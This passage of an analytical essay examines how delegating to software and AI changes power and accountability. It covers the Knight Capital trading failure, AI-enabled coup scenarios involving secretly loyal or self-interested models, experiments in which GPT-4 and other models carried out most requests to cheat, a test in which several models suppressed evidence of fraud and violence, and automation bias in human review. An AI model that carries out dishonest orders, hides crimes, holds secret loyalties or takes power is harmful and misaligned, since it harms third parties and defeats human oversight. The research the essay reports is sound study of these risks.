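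A fault at Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had some chances to prevent this. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. One account filling with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading. Staff then tried to repair the program while it was still sending orders. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old function on those servers as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the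 market.

In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Other investors got better or worse prices because a technician had missed a server. Speed greatly increased Knight's effect on other people, but for 45 minutes nobody at Knight was choosing that effect.

### One instruction for every case

A director who wants 1,000 caseworkers to apply a stricter test has to send a memo, train people and deal with those who misread or ignore it. If software decides the claims, a programmer can change the test in the afternoon and it will apply to every claim decided that evening. Caputo counted this as an advantage of software when the change corrects an error, but a harmful change spreads just as quickly.

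Lazar's example is COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. An individual could once influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. Northpointe's chief executive can now do so by choosing one understanding of fairness over another. The program's scores can mean the same level of risk for every racial group, or it can produce false alarms at the same rate for every group, but usually not both. Judges still make the decisions, but this choice influences thousands of cases.

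Lazar's *Lecture I* (2024) explains why this form of power is unusual. Laws and languages shape what millions of people can do, but they change slowly and nobody can change them alone. A human go-between, such as Iago in *Othello*, can tailor his manipulation to his victim but can work on only a few people at once. The platforms through which people now meet, trade and get their news reach as many people as a law does, and their owners can adjust them at will and for each user. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, changed Facebook's News Feed to reduce the spread of politically divisive posts.

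Lazar writes that leaders can do this "without relying on anyone else's voluntary or intentional compliance". Taken literally, that is too strong, since engineers have to write and release the change. Lazar himself says that a platform's effects are often unintended because users resist it or use it for their own purposes. But Zuckerberg needs the cooperation of very few people compared with the billions he affects.

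Lazar thinks good results don't fully justify such power. The people who hold it should also follow proper procedures, such as explaining their decisions and hearing challenges to them, and should have the authority to make those decisions. The people running a feed that makes politics calmer could still lack that authority and fail to follow those procedures.

### A wider span of control

A manager's **span of control** is the number of people she can direct. If everyone in charge can direct eight others, the head of a firm with 4,096 workers needs eight directors, 64 managers and 512 supervisors, which makes 585 people in charge, including her. If software schedules and checks the work so that each person in charge can direct 64 others, the head needs only 64 supervisors.

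Her instructions also lose less of their content on the way down the flatter firm. If 90% of an instruction survives each handover from one person to the next, about 66% survives the four handovers in the taller firm and 81% survives the two in the flatter firm.

For much of the 20th century, American firms added administrators faster than workers. *The Ghost of Middle Management* (Vertesi and Enriquez, 2025) cites figures of 18 administrators per 100 workers in 1929 and 30 in 1970. Investors pressed firms to cut this administrative layer in the 1990s, and the platforms that assign gig work through an app never had it.

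Vertesi and Enriquez argue that these platforms automated only part of the middle manager's job. Software took over the tasks that were easy to express in numbers, such as allocating jobs and measuring how quickly workers finish them. Workers now do the rest without pay, including deciding what to do when instructions don't fit the circumstances. A courier whose app sends her to an address that doesn't exist has to work out what to do herself, and the app may penalise her whether or not she follows its instructions.

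A platform's owner can direct a very large workforce partly because she has stopped managing some of what it does. She still controls pay and access to work, which matter most for power over couriers. Removing layers of management may not reduce the total number of managers. One study that Vertesi and Enriquez cite found that firms that tried to reduce middle management ended up with more managers than before.

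### Subordinates who refuse, delay or report

When someone missed a payment on a leased car, the lender traditionally had to send a debt collector, who might be slow or sympathetic. Lazar describes contracts under which software disables the car until payments resume. The borrower owes the same amount, but the lender no longer depends on anyone's willingness to collect it.

Subordinates can also expose an abuse. Suppose the director of the benefits agency secretly orders her staff to reject claims from a district that votes for the opposition. If each of *n* subordinates would independently report her with a probability of 1%, the chance that nobody does is

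0.99ⁿ.

If each person who knows why claims are being rejected has an independent 1% chance of speaking out, the chance that all of them stay silent is about 37% with 100 subordinates and about 0.004%, or one in 23,000, with 1,000. A large staff can therefore be dangerous to the person directing it even if no member is especially brave. If software rejects the claims and only ten people know why, the chance of silence is about 90%.

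However, real subordinates don't decide independently, because they work for the same boss, fear the same punishment and watch what their colleagues do. The director may have promoted people for their loyalty, or told each of them only a small part of the plan. One person's report can also encourage others to come forward.

A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose there is an even chance that the staff are too frightened for anyone to report. If they aren't, each person reports with a probability of 2%. The average person's chance of reporting is still 1%, but the results are quite different:

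| People who know | Chance nobody reports if they decide independently | Chance nobody reports if they may share the same fear |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50% |

If fear can silence everyone, adding staff will never bring the chance of silence below 50%. An outside auditor, or anyone else who doesn't depend on the director, would help more than another 900 caseworkers. Both calculations give only the chance of a report, which may not lead anyone to act.

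Refusals don't always prevent an order from taking effect. Davidson and colleagues mention the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy each left office rather than comply, but the next official in line carried out the order. The two refusals still mattered because the country learned from them what Nixon was doing.

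Not every refusal is admirable. In 2015 a county clerk in Kentucky refused to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples after the Supreme Court had ruled that they could marry, whereas software would have issued them. An elected government can fairly expect its lawful decisions to be carried out, and officials who delay them can be abusing power rather than checking it. But if an organisation removes its subordinates' ability to obstruct good orders, they can't obstruct bad ones either.

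### Taking power without supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups* applies this reasoning to whole countries. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Each group can withdraw its cooperation, and soldiers have often refused to help with coups. If AI systems could do all of this work and obeyed one person, she wouldn't need these groups to cooperate.

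Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which delegating to software could increase a leader's power. In one, a leader openly replaces people with AI systems loyal to him. They imagine a head of state who, during a military crisis, insists that new robot soldiers follow his orders as commander-in-chief. The developer trains the robots to obey both him and the law but doesn't settle which takes priority, so some of them carry out illegal orders.

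An AI system's loyalty could also be secret. The chief executive of an AI company might have AI systems, rather than employees, build the next generation of models, and tell them to make those models secretly serve him. The new models would do the same to their successors, some of which might eventually control weapons. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims, although Davidson and colleagues said in 2025 that this deception was basic and easy to discover.

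The last route is exclusive access to the most capable systems, which a few executives or officials might keep to themselves and use for planning, hacking and designing weapons. They might not need to match a whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

The argument requires AI that surpasses the best human experts in these fields and robots that can replace soldiers. Davidson and colleagues said both were far beyond the systems of April 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the first two routes also require governments and armies to put the systems in important positions. Davidson and colleagues don't say how many leaders would want to seize power this way.

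The plotters would also need some human cooperation, but earlier. Generals, legislators and judges would have to let machines replace soldiers and officials before anyone knew what orders the machines would receive. They could refuse, but an equipment purchase is harder to refuse than an order to fire on a crowd. Davidson and colleagues expect competition between countries to push armies towards automation, and crises to reduce scrutiny.

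A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI-enabled coups* raised a different difficulty. Someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI systems have their own aims, they could take the power for themselves. Davidson and colleagues accept this possibility and say a coup might succeed for a while before the AI took over. This offers little reassurance to everyone else, and it would deter only a plotter who recognised the risk.

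Davidson and colleagues think preparing now could make the danger of a coup very low. They want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. They also want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and independent groups to examine the models for secret loyalties. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to taking power, but they argue for introducing them early because a leader may never try without a clear opportunity.

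### The supplier's share of the power

The examples so far mostly assume that the principal controls the software, but often a supplier does. During the Covid pandemic, public health authorities wanted phone apps to help trace people's contacts. To work well on iPhones and Android phones, the apps had to use a system designed by Apple and Google. The two companies chose a design that protected privacy but couldn't feed information to human contact tracers. Lazar objects that health authorities in democracies, rather than two companies, had the authority to decide how to balance these aims. He doesn't argue that the companies struck the wrong balance.

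Suppliers of language models can have a similar influence on managers. Taejin Park of the Bank for International Settlements tested this in *Behavioural feasible set*, his term for the range of recommendations a model will realistically make. A developer trains its model towards values such as safety and honesty before anyone buys access to it. A firm that buys access can write instructions and supply information, but it can't undo that training.

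Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with one option that fitted the values developers say they train for and another that served a legitimate business aim such as profit. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can either carry on and monitor it or halt production and find the source. Park gave the models each dilemma in neutral terms, then with a sentence or two added about shareholders' returns, a financial crisis or competition. He collected 50 answers to each version, or 4,000 from each model.

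He compared two versions of Meta's Llama, one before and one after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. He also tested a GPT model from OpenAI and a Claude model from Anthropic. A reversal means the model favoured the developer's values when the question was neutral but chose the business option in most of its answers under pressure.

| Model | Dilemmas in which it initially favoured the developer's values | Reversals under pressure |
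|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama after training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

Comparing the two Llama versions gives the best evidence that training caused the change, because they share the same underlying design. But some of the difference may be due to chance. In the ten dilemmas where untrained Llama favoured the developer's values, it did so in only 58% of its answers on average, so a small random shift could count as a reversal.

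Park also calculates how far a model has to move before it changes its recommendation. If it favours an option with probability *p* in neutral conditions, the distance to an even split is

−½ ln[4*p*(1 − *p*)].

This distance is 0.51 for a model that favours the option 90% of the time and 1.61 for one that favours it 99% of the time. Training limits how far the firm's instructions can move the model, and if that limit is smaller than the distance, rewording the question won't reverse the recommendation. Park can't observe the limit directly and infers it from how the models behave under a few short prompts, so a more determined manager might move a model further than he did.

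The suppliers also differed in dilemmas about harm to third parties, where GPT reversed its recommendation in 78% of the tests and Claude in 11%. Neither did so in any test about physical safety or honesty. A firm that chooses a supplier therefore partly chooses, probably without knowing it, which trade-offs its managers will hear a case for.

In a second experiment, the Llama models ranked five groups by priority in eight business decisions. The untrained version put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. After training, shareholders came first in 28% and customers in 42%. Training changed which groups the model favored but hardly changed the overall imbalance between them. A firm that bought the model could not know this without running a similar test.

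Most people would be glad that a model won't recommend running a contaminated food factory, even if the manager fears bankruptcy. In Park's more troubling hypothetical example, the law requires a firm to allocate scarce medical treatment by clinical need, but the supplier's training against discrimination might keep the model from recommending this allocation. Park initially considered Google's Gemini too, but left it out of the main analysis because it refused to answer many of the questions.

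The commercial models were small versions that newer ones have since replaced, so the percentages may be out of date. A manager can also ignore the advice, so she keeps formal authority while the supplier gains some of the real authority. Park suspects firms will hand over the decisions their staff argue about most, because a model that leans firmly one way can settle them. Over time, firms may get worse at settling such arguments themselves.

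Delegating to software can increase organisations' power over claimants, workers or customers, but the organisation that delegates may not get all of the increase. An agency keeps most of the added power if it writes its own rules and can change them, but if it buys a model, it shares that power with the supplier, which may also serve hundreds of other organisations.

### Software that gets out of hand, and software that refuses

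A delegate that misreads its instructions can leave the principal with less control than she had before. Knight's managers, for example, could have told a human trader to stop. Lazar says a system may itself hold power, rather than just being a tool of someone else's power, when it learns its own behaviour and acts too fast or on too large a scale for its designers or users to control effectively. He means that the system makes choices that affect people and that nobody else is really making, not that it is conscious or morally responsible.

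A system can be useful to the person who delegates to it even if she doesn't control it perfectly. A director who wants to reject claims from the opposition district may not care if the software also wrongly rejects some of her own supporters' claims. Errors reduce her power only if they spoil something she wants or cause someone else to intervene. Because they sometimes can, imperfect control is still a good objection to the idea that delegation always empowers the person delegating.

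Models can also refuse orders, which might restore some of the protection that human subordinates gave. In 59 of the 60 tests in which Park put Claude under pressure, Claude did not choose the business option in any of its 50 answers. Few groups of 50 employees would be so consistent. A model trained to reject an order to discriminate might still refuse when frightened caseworkers would comply.

If a model's refusals are less consistent, a director can get past them by repeating the request. Suppose a model refuses an abusive request 99 times in 100, independently each time. The chance that it refuses 100 attempts in a row is only 37%, and the director needs it to agree only once. A human subordinate who receives the same improper request 100 times is likely to tell somebody, whereas a model that refuses usually doesn't report the request. In experiments, models have also often carried out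 dishonest requests that human agents refused.

Davidson and colleagues point out that people can also deceive AI systems more easily than human staff, because the systems know less about the circumstances. For example, the director could falsely tell the model that investigators have found widespread fraud in the district, but a caseworker who lives there would know that this was untrue.

A model's tendency to refuse instructions also depends on whoever trains it. A developer can weaken that tendency, and a principal who controls her own model's training can remove it. Employers don't create their human subordinates' consciences in this way, although they can choose whom to hire.

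### Logs and who can read them

A caseworker who rejects a claim because she dislikes the claimant may leave no trace of her reason. Software can easily record every step, and an auditor can test it in ways that wouldn't work on people. The auditor could submit 1,000 invented claims, change only the district in each, and see whether the decisions change. A caseworker would soon notice the test and could behave better until the auditor left.

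The Knight case shows how much investigators can learn about a software failure. The SEC used its legal power to investigate and established which part of the program had failed, how many servers the technician had missed, and when the first warning email went out. Knight settled the case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. It was the first time the SEC had enforced its rule on brokers' access to the markets (SEC, 2013).

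However, logs usually belong to the principal, and she can use them to watch the people below her more easily than they can use them to watch her. Software that scans employees' messages for rule violations can also help an employer find out who has been talking to a journalist. If the director of the benefits agency controls the logs, she can deny outsiders access or delete the entries about the opposition district. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend security that even a company's own senior executives can't bypass, and want developers to share information about their systems with outsiders. A log can partly replace a subordinate who might have reported the director, but only if somebody she can't dismiss can read it.

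## Do people behave worse when they act through a machine?

The director who wanted to reject claims from the opposition's district intended to do wrong before she had any software. But delegation may also change what people are willing to ask for. Someone who would never falsify a report herself might give a program a target that it can reach only by falsifying one. Experiments suggest that people do this, and that whether they do depends a great deal on how they give their instructions.

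### Selfishness through another person

Economists had seen something similar with human delegates. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), principals repeatedly chose between deciding how much money to share with a recipient and hiring an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. The principals tended to pick the agents who gave least. Because principals only had to choose between agents, they never had to refuse a recipient money themselves.

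However, principals are sometimes less generous than delegates. *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020) let principals choose whether to delegate, and those who kept the decision gave less than the delegates did. People who are comfortable being selfish may not feel a need to delegate.

Delegating can also protect a principal from other people's anger. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured this in *Shifting the Blame* with students in Zurich. Groups of four divided 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. The principal could give everyone five points, or give herself and a second player nine each and the other two players one each. She could also let the second player choose between these splits. One of the other two could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the other players.

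| Who chose the unfair split | Average points taken from the principal | Average points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The principal | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second player, after the principal delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |

Delegating was also the most profitable choice, leaving principals with 5.93 points on average, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. When punishment was possible, 56% of principals delegated, compared with 17% when it wasn't. In a version with ten rounds, delegation became more common over time, and the victims didn't learn to blame the principals for it.

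Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people hold a player responsible in proportion to how much her move raised the chance of the unfair result. Based on the choices players actually made, that chance was about 39% at the start, 40% once the principal had delegated, and 100% once the second player had chosen the unfair split. By this measure, the principal bears about 2% of the responsibility (one percentage point out of 61). But the victims directed about a quarter of the two players' punishment at her, perhaps because she could have guaranteed a fair split and didn't.

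Software can't lose points, and the closest thing to it in this experiment was a computerised die that chose the unfair split 40% of the time. Principals who left the choice to the die lost 2.98 points if it came out unfair, compared with 4.64 if they chose the unfair split themselves. Using the die therefore reduced the blame on principals, but by less than delegating to a person did. Delegating to an AI agent might reduce it more than the die did because, unlike a die, an AI agent appears to make choices.

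A delegate doesn't need real power to be useful in this way. Oexl and Grossman (2013) found that people punished selfish choices less when the chooser acted through an intermediary who could do nothing to make the outcome fair. But the tactic can backfire if it is obvious. *Shifting Blame?* (2018) found that using a spokesperson to announce an unfair decision increased punishment. Spokespeople tended to express regret rather than give reasons, and recipients seem to have seen this as an attempt to shift blame.

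### Ten rolls of a die

People also cheat less than they could, even when nobody will punish them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether delegating to a machine weakens this restraint. They used a task in which people see a die roll, report the number and earn one cent per spot reported. Hundreds of studies have used this task, and behaviour in it predicts real-world dishonesty such as dodging fares on public transport.

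Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35. An honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported a six every time earned 60, so the most anyone could gain by cheating was 25 cents.

In Study 1, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a program do it. Those who delegated wrote a rule for each possible roll, chose a set of example reports to train the program on, or set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

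| Method | What a dishonest participant had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls herself | Enter a false number | About 95% |
| Writing rules | Write, for example, that the program should report a six when the roll is a one | About 75% |
| Choosing training data | Pick examples from a player who had cheated | About 50% |
| Setting a goal | Turn the dial away from accuracy | About 15% |

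Study 2 repeated this with 801 people and let those in the delegation groups report for themselves if they preferred. Among those who delegated, the results were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues had expected the dial and the training data to attract more people than the rules, but about half delegated with each method. There was no sign that people sought out a machine that took vague instructions so that they could cheat, though they cheated more when they used one.

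These simple programs contained no language model. The one behind the dial raised numbers at random until the total reached the level the participant had asked for. Because the programs did whatever the principals chose, Studies 1 and 2 concern only the principals' behavior.

### Why a vague goal makes cheating easier

Köbis and colleagues assume that dishonesty has a **moral cost**, the discomfort of seeing yourself as a cheat or being seen as one. Someone who writes a rule turning ones into sixes has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit only expresses a wish to earn more and leaves the program to work out how. The person using the dial can tell herself that she never asked for a false report, although false reports were the only way to earn more in this task. The owner who gave her lateness software an income target was in a similar position, because she never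 had to decide to dismiss the father of a sick child.

Businesses often set goals like this. One supplier marketed its rent-setting software as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Justice Department later sued over alleged price-fixing, though probably nobody had told the software to fix prices.

Some of the difference between the methods, however, may come from how many dishonest options each one offered. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been honest 14% of the time, close to the 15% found in the experiment. People who chose at random among the three sets of training data would have been honest 33% of the time.

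It is unlikely to explain all of the difference. Köbis and colleagues got the same main results when they compared the numbers people had the program report instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, also reports in its summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, that between a third and a half of dishonest dial-users cheated to the maximum, compared with the one in six that random settings would have produced.

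Honesty fell from 95% to 75% when people wrote explicit rules, a drop that Köbis and colleagues hadn't predicted and that vagueness can't explain. One possibility, which they didn't test, is that a person reporting for herself has to lie again at each roll, up to eight times in this series, whereas someone writing rules decides once.

### Asking in plain language

People now instruct AI agents in ordinary sentences, much as they would an employee. In Study 3, 390 people wrote instructions for a human delegate and for a chatbot, and also reported die rolls themselves. Participants said they had meant about 25% of the instructions to ask for some cheating, while independent readers put the figure at 40%. Participants did not ask for significantly more cheating from the chatbot than from the human.

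That 25% is about the same as for written rules and far below the figure for the dial, although a sentence can be as vague as a dial setting. Some people were explicit, and the institute quotes one instruction that read "please cheat for the maximum". Perhaps having to write a request makes people notice what they are asking for.

Study 4 replaced the dice with a tax return. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid 35% of what they declared to the Red Cross. Hiding a dollar therefore gained a participant 35 cents at the charity's expense. On average, principals wanted the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the human to declare 85.0%. The difference is statistically significant but small, though Köbis and colleagues point out that two percentage points would still matter to a tax authority. They had excluded about 30% of the people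 they recruited, mostly for giving instructions that made no sense.

Principals can also get what they want by choosing a delegate instead of instructing one. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues showed people the past reports of several delegates and let them pick. People preferred dishonest delegates, as Hamman's principals had preferred stingy ones, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. This may be the more worrying finding for anyone who buys an AI agent based on its results, because they can choose the most profitable product without asking how it makes the money.

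Delegation can also make people less selfish. Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, found this in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Cheating on a die roll earns money with no visible harm to the cheat, but a player who contributes too little in the group game may lose along with everyone else.

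### What the delegates did with the requests

Köbis and colleagues then gave the die-roll instructions to 975 people acting as human delegates and to OpenAI's GPT-4, and did the same with the tax instructions. The human delegates could earn a small bonus for doing what the principal wanted, so refusing cost them money. Nearly all delegates of both kinds were honest when asked to be. These are the shares of requests for full cheating that they carried out in full:

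| Delegate | Die rolls | Tax return |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 42% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 93% | 61% |

It made no difference to this pattern whether the principal had written the instruction for a person or for a machine.

Principals asked human and machine delegates for about the same amount of cheating, so the delegates account for most of the difference in outcomes. In the die-roll study, 55 of the 390 principals asked the machine for full cheating, or about 141 in every 1,000. Human delegates would cheat fully on about 59 of those 141 requests, and GPT-4 on about 131.

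Three more models gave similar results. In a separate run of the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of requests for full cheating, and Meta's Llama 3.3 with 79%. All four complied less often with the tax requests, but still at least 58% of the time. Köbis and colleagues suggest that compliance was lower because tax evasion is a familiar offence.

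In the tax game reported in the working-paper version by Köbis and colleagues, human delegates and GPT-4 were equally likely to refuse requests for full tax evasion outright. Both declared all the income in 35% of cases, so it would be too generous to conclude that people have consciences and models don't. But humans declared part of the income in another 39% of cases, compared with only 4% for GPT-4. They were much more likely to cheat less than the principal had asked. The Red Cross still receives some money when a delegate does this, and a principal who switches to software loses this partial resistance.

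The human delegates were also strangers working online for a few cents. They had no career to protect and would never meet the principal. Employees who fear for their jobs might comply far more often than 42% of the time, so the gap between people and software may be smaller in a real office.

### Telling the model not to

Köbis and colleagues tried adding three messages to the instructions. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness. The second was a statement that misreporting the die roll, or the income, is dishonest. The third was a prohibition, such as "you are not permitted to misreport income under any circumstances". They put each message either in the system prompt, where a developer or operator would normally put it, or at the end of the principal's own instruction.

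The prohibition worked best in both tasks when it came at the end of the principal's instruction. In the die-roll task, any of the messages in either position made GPT-4 mostly honest. The three newer models kept cheating in most cases unless they received the prohibition at the end of the instruction. In the tax task, all three messages led to mostly honest returns when they came at the end of the instruction, except with Llama. The specific reminder had no significant effect in the system prompt.

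A prohibition on cheating had more effect after the user's words than in the system prompt, even though system prompts are supposed to take precedence. This makes cheating harder to prevent, because a principal who wants to cheat won't add the prohibition herself. The operator's software would have to attach it to each of her requests, and the operator would need to know beforehand what kind of cheating to forbid. That is easy with a die roll, but a firm's purchasing agent could be dishonest in hundreds of ways.

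### How far the result holds for newer models

Every model in these experiments dates from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the systems people use now behave. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts that dishonesty will increase as delegation spreads, because developers design AI systems to please their users. Later tests show that models from different developers now behave very differently from one another.

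*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested a much more serious request, to protect a company by suppressing evidence of fraud and violence. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 refused every time, and GPT-5.2 also always tried to warn other employees in the building. Two Claude models refused consistently. OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large suppressed the evidence every time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did so in nearly all of their runs, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking did so in half.

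Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the Claude models that refused to hide a violent crime, had carried out 98% of the requests to cheat at dice. A model that refuses to hide such a crime may therefore still pad an expense claim. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show exactly when models start to refuse, and the cover-up experiment doesn't show how many human employees would have refused.

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they act. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that reasoning made several open-weight models more honest when they made their own choices in moral dilemmas, but it did not test models that a principal had ordered to lie. In the cover-up experiment, several models wrote in their reasoning that they were hiding fraud and violence, and then hid them anyway.

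The claim that AI models will generally carry out dishonest requests is therefore out of date for serious crimes, where compliance now varies by model. The refusals in the cover-up experiment are weak evidence that models now respond differently to requests for the kind of small, profitable dishonesty that Köbis and colleagues studied. Finding out would require giving the original instructions to current models, which would be easy to do.

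### Making the principal say it

The findings about principals should hold up longer than the findings about models, since they concern people and didn't depend on any particular AI system. But the participants were Americans recruited online, and no one was going to investigate them for cheating over 25 cents. A manager deciding whether to falsify a safety record has more to gain and much more to lose. The tasks also left out colleagues, who might encourage someone to cheat or talk them out of it.

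Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding designs that let people who delegate claim ignorance of how the machine will interpret their instructions. They also want people to have the option of doing the task themselves, perhaps as the default. After trying both delegating and doing the task themselves, 74% of participants in Studies 3 and 4 said they would rather do such a task themselves in future.

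People were much more honest when they wrote explicit rules than when they used a dial, but most jobs are too varied for a principal to write a rule for every case. She could still set a goal if the software showed her what it would do before it started. In the die-roll task, it might have shown her that the rolls totaled 35 and that it would report 60. Some people would still approve, but they would have to approve a specific false report.

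## Does a human reviewer keep the decision in human hands?

A principal can still stop her software if she sees that it is about to report 60 for die rolls that add up to 35. Many organisations and legislatures rely on the same safeguard for decisions about jobs, loans and benefits. The software proposes a decision, and a person, often called a **human in the loop**, checks it and can reject it. The reviewer keeps control of the decision only if she judges each case herself instead of approving whatever the software proposes.

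This matters to many workers. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), an OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers at firms in six countries, found that about 90% of the American firms used software for at least part of a manager's job, such as giving instructions or monitoring and evaluating staff. The share averaged 79% across the four European countries and was 40% in Japan. A firm that only used a program to assign shifts would count, so these figures don't show how many firms let software choose whom to dismiss.

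### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a delivery company's software flags 400 couriers a day for suspected fraud, and an employee called Tom has to confirm or reject each flag. If he works eight hours without a break, he has 72 seconds per courier. He can read a summary and click a button in that time, but he can't phone the courier or find out whether the police had closed a road. If a proper check takes ten minutes, Tom can do 48 a day, and the company would need nine people to check all 400.

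More time won't help Tom if his screen shows only a fraud score and the location data that produced it, because he would have no information that the software didn't already have. He needs other evidence about the case, and he needs to know what courier fraud looks like and how the software tends to go wrong.

A reviewer also needs the power to overrule the system, which the assessors who use Australia's home-care tool don't have. Even a reviewer with the formal power to do so can have good reasons not to use it. If Tom rejects a flag on a courier, he may have to write an explanation and fall behind his daily target, and his manager may blame him if the courier turns out to be a cheat. He faces none of these problems if he confirms the flag.

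Review can also make decisions worse. Suppose 5% of the software's 400 flags are wrong, which is 20 errors, and Tom catches half of them but also rejects 2% of the correct flags. He removes ten errors and adds about eight, so the total falls only from 20 to 18. If 1% of the flags are wrong, he removes two errors and adds about eight, so the total rises from four to ten. These totals count both kinds of error equally, but a wrongly suspended courier loses his income, while the company may lose a few deliveries to a missed cheat. A company or a legislature could reasonably accept more missed cheats to avoid wrongful suspensions.

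### Following a machine that is wrong

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by having students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, these students caught it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their gauges showed it was wrong.

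Professionals also defer to automated suggestions, even though they have more training and more at stake than students in a simulator. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
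|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong.

Other estimates are lower. *Automation bias: a systematic review* (2012), by Kate Goddard and colleagues, pooled studies of software that advises doctors and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. The size of the effect depends on the task and on how much other information the reviewer has. Human reviewers may still be useful, but a legislature that requires a human check can't assume that the reviewer will catch most of the errors.

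### What the requirement does for the organisation

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examines 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms. He argues that, on the available evidence, people can't reliably do what most of these policies require. He also argues that the policies can legitimise flawed systems. An agency that wants to use a disputed risk score can answer its critics by promising that an official will always make the final decision, and the promise may get the system approved even if the official's review changes almost nothing.

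Green would require the agency to justify using any algorithm for that decision, and then to show by experiment that the proposed oversight works. The public could examine both arguments before the agency adopted the system. One objection is that this would also delay software that does better than the officials it replaces, who, as we have seen, can be quite bad at these decisions. But the proposal doesn't forbid such software. An agency with good evidence that its system outperforms its officials could present it, and wouldn't need to pretend that a reviewer was correcting the system's mistakes.

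The reviewer may also take the blame when the system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares this to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a **moral crumple zone**, the nearest human is blamed for the failure of a system she barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes.

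People in a crumple zone can still be at fault. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one and disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. It left one person to monitor a system that rarely required her to intervene, a task people do badly.

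If Tom's company wrongly suspends a courier, its records will show that Tom confirmed the flag, but probably not who decided that he should confirm 400 a day.

### Supervising an AI agent

Tom reviews one output at a time. Someone who supervises an AI agent has to follow its plan, the tools it chooses, what it sends to them and what they return, often faster than she can read. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that this kind of supervision weakens the abilities it depends on. They build on *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She pointed out that the better an automated system works, the less practice its operator gets for the rare times it fails.

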